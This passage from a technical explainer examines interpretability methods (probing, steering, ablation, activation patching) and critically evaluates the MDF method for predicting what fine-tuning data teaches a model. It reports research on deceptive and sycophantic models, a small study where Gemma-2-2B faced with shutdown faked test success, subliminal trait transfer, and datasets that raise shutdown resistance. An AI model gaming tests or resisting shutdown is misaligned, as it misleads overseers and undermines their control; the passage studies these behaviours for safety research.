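| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Parts of speech (fine-grained) | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily read where phrases start from BERT's activations, but deleting this information did not harm word prediction. Deleting dependencies, which were harder to read, ruined word prediction. Most of that damage came from the number of dimensions deleted, 738 of BERT's 768, because deleting 738 random ones was nearly as bad. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with importance for word prediction, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.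 Deleting phrase starts did lower accuracy, however, from 57.7% to 56.9%, when BERT had to fill in a masked word, as it does in training.

A single probe can mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. The probe's reading, however, changed far more when the second group was removed than when the first was. Part of the gap in flipped answers follows from the design, because Tiwari and colleagues had already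 sorted the features by how sensitive the output was to them.

A signal that can be read from a model's activations may also fail to change its behaviour when amplified. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout identified perfectly whether a statement was true, but adding the same direction in small doses, up to 8.6% of the typical length of a hidden state, produced no orderly change in the answers. Without the edit, the model never answered truthfully in this setting, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in truthful answers.

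### Which directions read best, and which steer best

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested the same directions for both purposes on Llama 3.1 8B. They covered deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes, meaning that a conversation could have serious real-world consequences. They computed directions using either the difference of means, which gives a contrast vector, or logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the two groups of examples. They compared three ways of pooling the tokens of a text, which were taking only the last one, averaging all of them, and taking a weighted average with learned weights. They used learned weights only with logistic regression, so there were five probes in total.

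The detection test used the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random example of the behaviour a higher score than a random example without it. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the steering test, the model read a transcript without the behaviour, with the vector added at the transcript's tokens, and answered whether the behaviour was present. A shift of 0 means that steering made no difference, and a shift of 1 means that the model answered as it does for transcripts that contain the behaviour. Every vector was scaled so that a coefficient of 1 covered the average gap between examples with and without the behaviour.

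On test data from outside the training set's source or domain, these directions did best:

| Behaviour | Best detector (AUROC) | Best steering vector (shift at a coefficient of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, all tokens averaged (0.72) | Difference of means (0.35) |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, all tokens averaged (0.77) | Difference of means (1.34) |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token (0.88) | Logistic regression, learned weights (0.77) |

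For deception, the AUROC covers two test sets combined, while the shift was measured only on the larger one. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high stakes, but the difference of means was better at steering them. On high stakes, the best detector produced a shift of only 0.32 when used as a steering vector.

For sycophancy the pattern reversed, probably in part because the sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last word. Averaging over all tokens diluted that difference, whereas the learned weights could concentrate on it. Bajwa and Poesio also never steered with last-token directions, so they didn't test how well the best detector of sycophancy would steer. The study is better evidence that detection and steering performance can differ than that either estimator is generally superior.

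The best layers also differed, with high stakes easiest to read at layer 20 and steering most effective at layers 6 to 10. This may be because a signal becomes easiest to read only after the model has mostly finished using it.

Whether a signal is steerable also depends on the choice of S. On real conversations, the high-stakes vector with a shift of 1.34 raised an AI judge's rating of the model's own replies only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. For sycophancy, the difference-of-means vector at a coefficient of 1 gave a shift of −0.92, so the model became less likely to report sycophancy in a transcript. But the rated sycophancy of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.4, while their coherence fell to 4.2. A researcher who measured only one of these outcomes could easily have been wrong about the other, although Bajwa and Poesio did not check the judge's ratings against human ones.

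### Adding and removing

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats addition as a test of sufficiency and removal as evidence of necessity. Removal subtracts the hidden state's whole component along the vector v, as in the earlier experiments on gender bias. If addition produces the behaviour, the signal at that strength is enough to produce it, given everything else in the hidden state. If removal stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on something along v. Removal is more relevant to whether the model uses the signal, because it starts from what the model computed by itself.

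*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports the effects of both adding and removing one direction linked to derailed answers. Adding it produced derailed answers. Removing it at all 80 layers, so that later layers couldn't restore it, cut the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing. The direction therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the behaviour.

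A null result from removal is much harder to interpret. Suppose two components, a and b, both store a signal with a value of 1, and the behaviour occurs whenever a + b is above 0.5. Removing either one leaves a sum of 1, so the behaviour continues unless the researcher removes both. Yet if both were 0, adding 1 to either would start the behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a case of this kind. Adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase the language's identity, probably because the direction is only part of a broader representation.

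*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a small study of Gemma-2-2B by an independent researcher, shows how hard such results can be to interpret. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the write-up under its rule against AI-written text, so the numbers are best treated as illustrative. The model had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could try honestly or set a variable that faked success. It cheated in 26% of unedited runs, in 44% after the researcher added a vector for calm and confidence, and in 4% after a push in the opposite direction. The researcher then trained probes to predict cheating from the hidden states and subtracted the probes' directions. In five of six tests, the rate of cheating changed by at most 10 percentage points.

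The author concludes that adding a direction can control cheating but suppressing a probe's direction can't. But each suppression test had a margin of error of 20 to 25 points, and the directions subtracted were not the ones that had worked when added. In one scenario, subtracting a vector for authorisation cut cheating from 65% to 20%, which suggests that the choice of direction matters more than whether it is added or subtracted. The probe directions may have tracked something that accompanies cheating without causing it, or the model may also have stored the relevant information elsewhere.

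Removal can also fail to remove the signal. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked this in BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". They edited the hidden states to change whether the subject was singular or plural, and used separately trained probes to check the result. *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the subject's number. Selectivity here means how well the edit preserved the number of the other noun, which is not Hewitt and Liang's use of the word. The harmonic mean of the two, 2CS / (C + S), is the edit's *reliability*. In BERT's last layer, the scores were:

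| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, the removal method in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, another removal method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, which switches singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the state towards the opposite value instead of deleting the property. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it has no natural target. English subjects are singular or plural, so no sentence provides an example of a state with neither. The finding that deleting phrase starts did no harm is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because the information may have survived. Switching values doesn't fully solve the problem, because no method was reliable in every layer. Completeness is also an imperfect measure, because a probe's reading after an edit can reflect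 information that the model never uses.

### Copying a state from another run

*Activation patching* copies all or part of a hidden state from one run of the model into another. The new value comes from a real input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength or a neutral point. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) defines two quantities that connect patching to mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The *total effect* T is the change in the output when one input replaces another. The *indirect effect* G through part of the network is the change in the output when only that part's state is copied from the other run. If a researcher copies the state at every position of one layer, G equals T exactly, because the later layers receive nothing else that differs between the inputs.

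In the loan example, the audit found that race made no difference to decisions, so T is about zero. Copying a whole layer between two applications that differ only in race would also change nothing on average. The researcher has to copy just the component along the race vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small differences, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

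G(whole state) ≈ G(race component) + G(everything else)

If the left side is zero, the model may not use the race component. Or it may use it while another part of the hidden state cancels the effect. For example, copying the race component might lower the approval score by 2 while copying everything else raises it by 2. Adding a large multiple of the race vector could lower approvals in either case, so steering alone doesn't show which is true.

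Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with patching on simple word tasks in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* Llama 3.1 8B was given ten examples of English words with Spanish translations and then asked to translate another word. In half of the prompts, the translations were shuffled among the examples. The team built a steering vector from the correct prompts and added it at the last token of the shuffled ones, at a single layer. They did the same with a Qwen model that was asked to put verbs into the past tense. In the table, 1 is the gain from copying the last token's states from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at that layer and every later one.

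| Edit at a single layer | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Other vectors of the same length | −0.316 to 0.085 | 0.175 to 0.665 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| State copied from the correct prompt | −0.015 | 0.014 |

In Llama, the vector steered the model, and the effect was specific to that vector. But when Shih and colleagues copied in the state that the model itself computes on a correct prompt, it had almost no effect. The steering vector was 26 times as long as the typical natural difference in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. Steering therefore worked without reproducing anything the model normally does at that point. The model could still have a usable signal for the task, either at other tokens or built up over several layers.

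Shih and colleagues also found a signal that a model does use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a list of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a bit, a value of 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the hidden state without changing the written text. If the model was computing with the bit, it should apply the next move to the edited value, rather than give the same answer whatever the move. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the team changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. This is much stronger evidence of use than a changed answer alone, but it requires an exact rule for what should follow from the signal, which nobody has for racial bias.

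Patching has its own weakness, because copying only part of a state creates a combination that neither run contained. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described how such a patch can work by activating a dormant pathway, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions produce unnatural states, sometimes harmlessly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on all the test prompts, much like the neuron in the loan example, and could be switched off to test whether a successful patch depended on them. When they trained a patch to change a model's choice between "he" and "she", the planted pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the cases where the patch succeeded. This did not hold for pathways designed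 to keep every neuron within its normal range.

Such shortcuts seem to be rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for patches that Liu and Chen had barred from using the main signal. Their check can miss pathways made of neurons that each stay within their normal range.

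How a researcher chooses the direction affects how large its causal effect appears. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in a small Qwen model to change its verdict on film reviews as much as possible. Copying that one direction just before the output moved the verdict three times as far as replacing the entire review. Most of this excess disappeared across the models they tested when they instead trained the direction to match the total effect. A contrast vector avoids this problem if the researcher fixes it before looking at any decisions. To test whether race matters in the loan model, it is better to copy the component along such a vector at its natural size than to search for the direction that changes approvals most.

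## Predicting what a dataset will teach a model before training

Developers usually find out what a dataset teaches a model by training it and then testing it. The effects can be hard to foresee. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that a dataset of business skills turned out to make Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's models, more dishonest after deployment. Wang and colleagues call the task of predicting such effects before training *Data2Behavior*, and MDF is their method for it. MDF depends on the claim that a signal in a training set shows what a model would learn from that set. Researchers can check this claim by training the model afterwards.

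### The task and the method

Data2Behavior asks for a function Ψ that takes a training set D and a model M that has not trained on it. The function returns how often the model would show some unintended behaviour after training:

predicted rate = Ψ(D, M)

The task is to predict behaviours that neither people nor language models can foresee by reading the data. Wang and colleagues also define a version of the task for single training examples, but they tested only whole datasets.

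MDF has three steps:

1. Compute the dataset mean vector of D at every layer, from last-token hidden states.
2. Give the model a test question and, at every layer, add α times that layer's mean vector to the hidden state.
3. Sample answers, score each one for the behaviour and average the scores. The average is the prediction.

If the behaviour is a preference for pandas, the test question asks for the model's favourite animal. An answer scores 1 if it contains "panda" and 0 if it doesn't.

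### Datasets, models and comparisons

Four of the datasets each carry a hidden preference, for pandas, New York City, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. A model instructed to love pandas made the panda set by continuing lists of numbers. In one example, the prompt gives 195, 323, 338 and the response is 343, 358, 373. The other three sets contain small tasks, such as producing a rhyme scheme. Human annotators and language models screened out anything that seemed related to the preference. Training on such data can still pass on the preference, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. The "normal" data used for comparison has similar tasks and no hidden preference.

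The other four datasets concern safety. Two contain 100 harmless instructions each, with answers. One covers safety topics such as data security, and the other avoids them. The remaining two contain 6,000 pieces of code each, secure in one and insecure in the other. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in conversations unrelated to code.

Wang and colleagues used all eight datasets with Qwen3-14B, and only the panda and New York sets with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it. To measure the true effects, they fine-tuned the models with three passes over the data. They then asked the models the preference questions or gave them 200 attack prompts meant to trick them into helping with something harmful. The models answered each prompt ten times, and a classifier judged whether the answers to the attacks were unsafe.

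MDF was compared with three other predictors. The first searched the data for keywords. In the second, GPT-4o was given an explanation of subliminal learning and rated the data for signs of the preference. Both returned zero for every preference dataset. The third added a random vector in place of the dataset mean.

### Predicted and actual preferences

The table shows how often the models named the target, in percent.

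| Model | Dataset | Before training | After training | MDF prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | New York | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Panda | 1.6 | 63.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | New York | 15.2 | 17.4 | 38.6 |
| Gemma-3-12b | Panda | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12b | New York | 2.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

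The size of the change MDF predicted was a poor guide to the size of the actual change. On Qwen3-14B, its predictions were close for pandas and the UK, but for Reagan it predicted a rise of about 13 percentage points and training produced a rise of 89. On Qwen2.5-32B, it predicted a rise of 23 points for New York, and the actual rise was 2.

MDF predicted that training on the New York data would increase Qwen3-14B's preference for the city, but the preference nearly disappeared. The rate fell to 3.4%, and training on the normal data lowered it even further, to 0.8%. The New York data therefore pushed the model slightly towards New York relative to the normal data, so the hidden preference probably didn't cause the drop. Something else about fine-tuning on these short tasks seems to have removed most mentions of the city.

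The scoring may have contributed. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write out its reasoning before answering, and they considered this reasoning when counting mentions. If naming New York as one of several options counted as a preference, a model that reasoned less after training would appear to have lost its preference for the city. Whatever the cause, MDF does not represent the general effects of fine-tuning. Comparing a dataset with its normal counterpart, both before and after training, would have separated those effects from the effect of the hidden preference.

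### Predicted and actual safety

Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of the attacks.

| Training data | Unsafe after training (%) | MDF prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with safety topics | 41.85 | 47.25 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 44.85 | 52.10 |
| Secure code | 47.85 | 45.05 |
| Insecure code | 45.40 | 44.85 |

All four rates rose, as MDF predicted. MDF also correctly predicted that the instructions without safety topics would do more harm than those with them. Secure code made the model less safe than insecure code did, the opposite of what one would expect if flaws in the code caused the harm. MDF predicted this order too, but its predictions for the two code sets differ by only 0.20 points, or four answers out of 2,000.

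MDF ranked the four datasets mostly in the wrong order. It rated both instruction sets as more dangerous than both code sets, but training on code did more damage. A developer who used these predictions to choose the safest dataset would have picked insecure code, which was only the third safest.

A simple way to judge the predictions is to compare them with a forecast that training will change nothing. The table gives the average distance between forecast and result, in percentage points.

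| Test | MDF | Forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|
| Four preferences, Qwen3-14B | 40.5 | 46.0 |
| Four safety datasets, Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Two preferences, Qwen2.5-32B | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Two preferences, Gemma-3-12b | 1.2 | 1.7 |

MDF is slightly more accurate each time. It predicted the direction of change correctly in 10 of the 12 cases in the two result tables. It predicted no change for pandas on Gemma, where the rate rose, and a rise for New York on Qwen3-14B, where the rate fell. Always predicting a rise would have been correct in 11 cases. These datasets can't show whether MDF distinguishes harmful training data from harmless data, because nearly all of them raised the rate of the behaviour in question.

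### Cost and the four-example result

MDF is cheap compared with training. These are the GPU times in seconds on a single A100, a data-centre chip:

| Model | Dataset | Fine-tuning | MDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Panda | 2,519 | 449 |
| Qwen3-14B | New York | 1,708 | 459 |
| Gemma-3-12b | Panda | 7,371 | 708 |
| Gemma-3-12b | New York | 5,643 | 657 |

MDF took 10% to 27% as long as fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues don't say whether these times cover one value of α or the whole search for a good one. If one value takes 449 seconds, trying every whole number from 1 to 8 could take up to about 3,600 seconds, which is longer than the fine-tuning.

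The method also needs very little data. The full Reagan set has 8,747 examples, but Wang and colleagues computed the mean vectors from as few as four. These are the resulting rates of naming Reagan, in percent, for three of the seven sample sizes they tried:

| Examples | α = −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 | 3.2 |
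| 256 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 |

At α = 2, four examples gave the same prediction as 256, possibly because the signal is spread evenly through the data, since a model instructed to admire Reagan wrote every example. Similarly, the LessWrong post *where do llm values come from* reports that when predicting how training changes a model's values, predictions from 1% of a dataset were close to those from all of it. The post also attributes this to a signal spread throughout the data.

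The other explanation, which is less favourable to MDF, is that four examples are enough because their content hardly matters. All text shares a common component, so the average of any four short tasks will be close to the average of any 256, and this component alone may make the model mention Reagan more often. Testing four examples from the normal data would have settled this, but Wang and colleagues don't report that result.

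The number of examples did matter at α = 3. With 32 or fewer, the rate fell to between 0% and 3.2%, but with 64 or more it stayed between 10.0% and 11.6%. An average of only a few texts keeps more of each text's peculiarities, which probably disrupt the model when α is high. Bas and Novak saw a similar pattern.

### Does MDF amplify a hidden signal?

Wang and colleagues write that MDF "causally amplifies" latent signals in the data. The edit certainly causes the change in the answers, but whether it does so by amplifying a risk signal is harder to establish. One test is to reverse the sign of α. If the vector contains a signal for unsafe behaviour, subtracting it should make the model safer, or at least no less safe. Wang and colleagues report these unsafety rates for the two instruction sets, in percent:

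| α | With safety topics | Without safety topics |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| −3 | 47.70 | 36.55 |
| −2 | 48.00 | 40.35 |
| −1 | 46.00 | 41.00 |
| 0 | 40.75 | 40.75 |
| 1 | 43.25 | 46.90 |
| 2 | 47.25 | 52.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

For the data without safety topics, the effect depends on the vector's sign. Adding the vector at α = 2 raised unsafety to 52.10%, while subtracting it left the rate nearly unchanged at 40.35%. The Reagan results also follow the sign.

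For the data with safety topics, unsafety rose to 47.25% at α = 2 and to 48.00% at α = −2. At a strength of 1, subtracting the vector raised unsafety more than adding it did. The prediction of 47.25% is poor evidence of a risk signal in that dataset because subtracting the vector raised unsafety about as much as adding it. A general disturbance of the model's refusals would explain this better.

Disturbance can't explain everything, though. At α = 2, the vectors from the two instruction sets gave rates almost five points apart, although each vector is an average over 100 harmless instructions and the two are probably similar in length. Each set is a rough control for the other, and the set with the higher rate here also had the higher rate after training. This is some of the better evidence in the study that the mean vectors contain information about the data they came from.

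Even where the sign matters, the result could have another explanation. Subtracting the vector could lower the rate of naming Reagan by removing the component common to all text, and at α = −3 the drop probably comes from damaged text. In the safety test, the near-zero rates at 3, 4 and −4 are also a sign of broken output rather than a safer model.

Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens on Gemma-3-12b and Qwen3-14B, with 200 examples from the New York data and 200 from the normal data. They compared the log-probability of "New York City" on the two sets at the 2nd, 8th, 64th and last tokens. It was nearly the same at the early tokens, but higher on the New York data at later ones. They conclude that a bias signal accumulates as the model processes more tokens.

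This only weakly supports the claim that the signal is readable. The texts in the two datasets differ more as they go on, so the probabilities of many words will also increasingly differ. A comparison with other cities would show whether New York stands out. On Qwen3-14B, the reading also didn't predict behaviour, because the model's preference for New York nearly disappeared after training.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got a negative result in an experiment close to a test of MDF's premise. They generated number lists with models biased towards particular animals, and training on these lists reliably passed on the preference. They then gave 512 biased lists and 512 ordinary ones to a model that hadn't been trained on either, and subtracted the average hidden states of the ordinary lists from those of the biased ones. Adding this difference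 to the model's hidden states did not coherently change its animal preferences. The logit lens showed nothing about animals either, and the vector didn't align with one made directly from text about the animal.

Hadley and Gultepe used smaller models (Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) than Wang and colleagues did, and a contrast vector at one layer instead of dataset means at every layer, so MDF may pick up something they missed. But their subtraction removed what biased and ordinary lists have in common, and the effect was absent from what remained. The rise that MDF predicted for pandas might therefore come from number lists in general. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the model named pandas when they added the mean of the normal lists, which is needed to check this.

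### How the predictions were chosen

The rate is missing because Wang and colleagues ignored changes below a certain size, since fine-tuning on any data shifts preferences a little. If training changed a preference by less than this threshold, they reported the rate from before training. If MDF predicted a change smaller than the threshold, they counted the prediction as unsuccessful and reported zero. They say the threshold differs between models and tasks but don't give its values.

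MDF has a score of zero for all four targets on the normal data, so a reader can't tell whether the normal lists left the panda rate at 13.4% or moved it most of the way to the threshold. It can also be unclear whether a zero is a rate or a change. For pandas on Gemma, the prediction of 0.0 could be a measured rate or a small change that Wang and colleagues set to zero. For New York on the normal data, zero is a prediction of no notable change, but the rate fell by 75 points. A reader who mistook that zero for a rate would think the prediction was accurate, because the trained model's rate was 0.8%.

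The choice of α is a bigger problem, because neither of the rules Wang and colleagues describe can set it without first seeing the model's answers. They tried values from 0 to 8. In the main text, they select "the best result". In the appendix, they select the largest value at which the model still writes coherently and the hidden behaviour shows most strongly.

In the safety experiment, both descriptions lead to α = 2, which gave the highest rate among the positive strengths and was the last before the output collapsed. The reported predictions for the two instruction sets are off by 5 and 7 points. At α = 1, they would have been 43.25% and 46.90%, within about 2 points of the trained model's results. So Wang and colleagues evidently didn't choose the "best" α by how closely it matched those results, but their rule favours large effects.

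A search for the highest rate also can't predict a decrease, because the range of α starts at 0, where the model is untouched, so the highest rate is at least the untouched rate. If α for New York came from this search, the method could not have predicted the drop, whatever the vector contained. None of the reported predictions for biased and safety data is below the untouched rate.

The random vector evidently didn't go through the same search. It gave rates of 1.7% for pandas, 0.8% for New York, 0.2% for Reagan and 0.4% for the UK, all far below the untouched model's rates, and 35.68% for safety, also below the untouched rate. With a free choice of α from 0 upwards, Wang and colleagues could have matched the untouched rates by choosing 0. They don't report the random vector's length or its α. The vector cut mentions of New York from 75.8% to 0.8%, which is a drastic change to the model,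 so they are comparing a vector whose strength was chosen for its visible effect with one that may have been far too strong.

### How large is the sampling error?

Some of the safety differences are small enough to be chance. With 200 prompts and ten answers each, there are 2,000 answers. If these were all independent, the standard error of a rate p = 0.4075 would be

√(p(1 − p) / 2,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

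But answers to the same prompt resemble one another. If all ten answers to each prompt were alike, there would effectively be only 200 observations, and the standard error would be 3.5 points. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two separately measured rates is therefore between about 3 and 10 points.

Pairing narrows this margin. The models before and after training answer the same prompts, so one can subtract the two rates for each prompt and average the differences. Prompts that are easy or hard for both models then add no noise. If half of the variation in the answers comes from differences between prompts, and training shifts every prompt's rate equally, pairing reduces the margin from about 7 points to about 2.

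With a margin of 2 to 3 points, three of the four training effects would be distinguishable from chance, but the 1.1-point rise after training on instructions with safety topics would not. The 2.45-point difference between secure and insecure code would be borderline. Results for individual prompts could settle both cases, but Wang and colleagues report only overall rates. The 0.20-point difference between their predictions for the two code sets is too small to mean anything.

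Choosing the highest of several noisy rates also biases the prediction upward. If a vector had no effect, taking the highest of three independent results would still make the prediction about 0.9 points too high. That error is small compared with a predicted rise of 11 points, but almost as large as the true effect of the data with safety topics. Results would also vary between repeated training runs on the same data, and the margins above don't include that variation.

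The preference results have similar limits. The rates are multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with 500 answers per test. If so, the rise from 2.6% to 4.2% for New York on Gemma has a margin of error of at least 2 points and may be due to chance. The 89-point rise for Reagan is too large to be due to chance.

### Mixed data, closed models and unknown behaviours

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, because MDF needs access to hidden states. They predicted the effects of whole datasets but can't yet identify which examples are responsible. They also expect prediction to be harder when only some of the examples carry the signal, as is usual in practice.

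Mixing a dataset with ordinary text dilutes its risk signal. Suppose the dataset's mean state has a risk component of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for ordinary text. If a tenth of the examples in a mixture come from this dataset and the rest are ordinary, the mixture's mean state has a risk component of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12. The excess over ordinary text shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, while the component common to all text stays as large as before. A tenfold increase in α would restore the excess, but Qwen3-14B stops writing coherent text at about α = 3.

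Only developers can use MDF on most commercial models, because it requires access to hidden states. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, left MDF out of their comparison of prediction methods for this reason. As the closest substitute, they used the rate at which a model misbehaves before training, and these forecasts did worse than chance. Little can be concluded about MDF from this result, because that rate contains no information about the dataset.

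Another objection, which *where do llm values come from* raises against Wang and colleagues' method, is that a researcher must know which behaviour to test for. She can compute the mean vectors without knowing this, but to get a prediction she has to ask about something specific, such as favourite animals. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, explain that this matters for safety because the dangerous trait is the one nobody has thought of. Researchers could test directly for a trait they already knew about.

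The objection limits what MDF can find, but a developer could still use it to test for a long list of known worries. With many behaviours, though, some rates will rise for reasons unrelated to the dataset. *where do llm values come from* faces a related problem when it scores how well a dataset matches each of 265 values. A high score for one value could come from a generic component that many datasets share, so the post uses the scores only to rank values against each other. The equivalent for MDF would be to check which behaviours a dataset's vector raises more than other datasets' vectors do.

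Egan and colleagues suggest a more open search. They amplify a direction in the model's weights until the model mentions the trait in answers to unrelated questions, then read those answers. One could try the same with a dataset mean by giving the model general prompts and looking for themes that don't appear when the mean comes from ordinary data. These themes would have to appear at low doses, before the text breaks down.

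### A fixed test

In a better test, researchers would preregister their method and predictions, publishing them before seeing the outcomes. They would choose α and the layers using a few practice datasets, then keep them fixed for all the others. An α of 1 would be a natural candidate, but researchers shouldn't judge it on the safety results above, because those results are the reason for suggesting it.

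For each new dataset, the researchers would record the rate when adding its mean vector and the rate when adding the mean vector of a matched normal dataset. The difference between the two would be the prediction. They would apply no threshold, and the prediction could be a decrease. They would do the same with random vectors of equal length. They would publish all these numbers before training the models, then train several times per dataset to show chance differences between runs.

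The outcome also needs a fixed definition. Chen and colleagues count a behaviour as having emerged only if its rise is statistically significant in a paired test on 200 questions and larger than the shift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. They added the second condition because, with so many paired questions, a shift of about half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Their datasets include harmless controls and mixtures in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples carry a problem, which would cover the mixed case that Wang and colleagues left open.

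Ye and colleagues have released 6,575 datasets that can also serve as test data. Each resembles ordinary training data but raises the rate of one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, in a model trained on it. Each dataset has only about 150 examples, and they measured the effects on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so repeating the training takes little compute. They kept a dataset only if the behaviour's rate after training was above the 95% confidence interval of its rate in the untrained model.

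That selection makes the collection unsuitable as the only test. Every dataset in the collection raises its target behaviour, so a forecaster who always predicted a rise would get a perfect score. So would any method that picks the highest rate from a range of doses. Researchers would have to add datasets with no effect, or ask about all eight behaviours for each dataset. The second option needs care because a dataset can raise behaviours other than its target.

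Chen and colleagues' scoring would penalise a forecaster that always predicts a rise, because only about 22% of the combinations of model, dataset and behaviour in their test set led to one. They use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the behaviour emerged and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. MDF predicts a rate of behaviour rather than the probability of a rise, so researchers would have to use the practice datasets to convert one into the other. They could also compare the predicted and actual changes directly, and check whether MDF still beats a forecast of no change when nobody can adjust α afterwards.

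## Why a dataset's average activation might predict the effect of training

MDF treats adding a dataset's average hidden state to a model as a stand-in for training the model on that dataset. It isn't obvious why this should work, since training changes the weights and MDF leaves them alone. The argument for it needs four premises:

1. Harmless-looking data can carry a trait.
2. A model that hasn't trained on the data already registers the trait in its hidden states when it reads the data.
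3. Fine-tuning shifts hidden states partly along a constant direction, the same for every input.
4. That direction resembles the data's average hidden state.

### Traits in harmless-looking data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025, is the clearest evidence that harmless-looking data can carry a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model gets a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls, then writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to owls and fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student develops a preference for owls. The effect also occurs with code and written-out reasoning, but mostly when teacher and student start from the same weights.

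Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single step of training. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, works through the case where the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one gradient step moves the student's weights in the direction

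JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of this step with the teacher's own movement is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher or at right angles to it, but never away from it. This holds whatever the outputs are about.

For example, a teacher and student might start from the same two weights and have one output. If the teacher's weights have moved by (1, 2) and the output's sensitivities to the weights are (1, 0.5), the two models' outputs differ by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Training then moves the student in the direction (2, 1). The dot product with (1, 2) is 4, so the step is partly towards the teacher. But a student with different starting weights might have sensitivities of (−1, 0). The same output difference would move it in the direction (−2, 0), which is away from the teacher because the dot product is −2. *Why Ghost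 Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that a shared starting point matters because it gives both models the same sensitivities, J.

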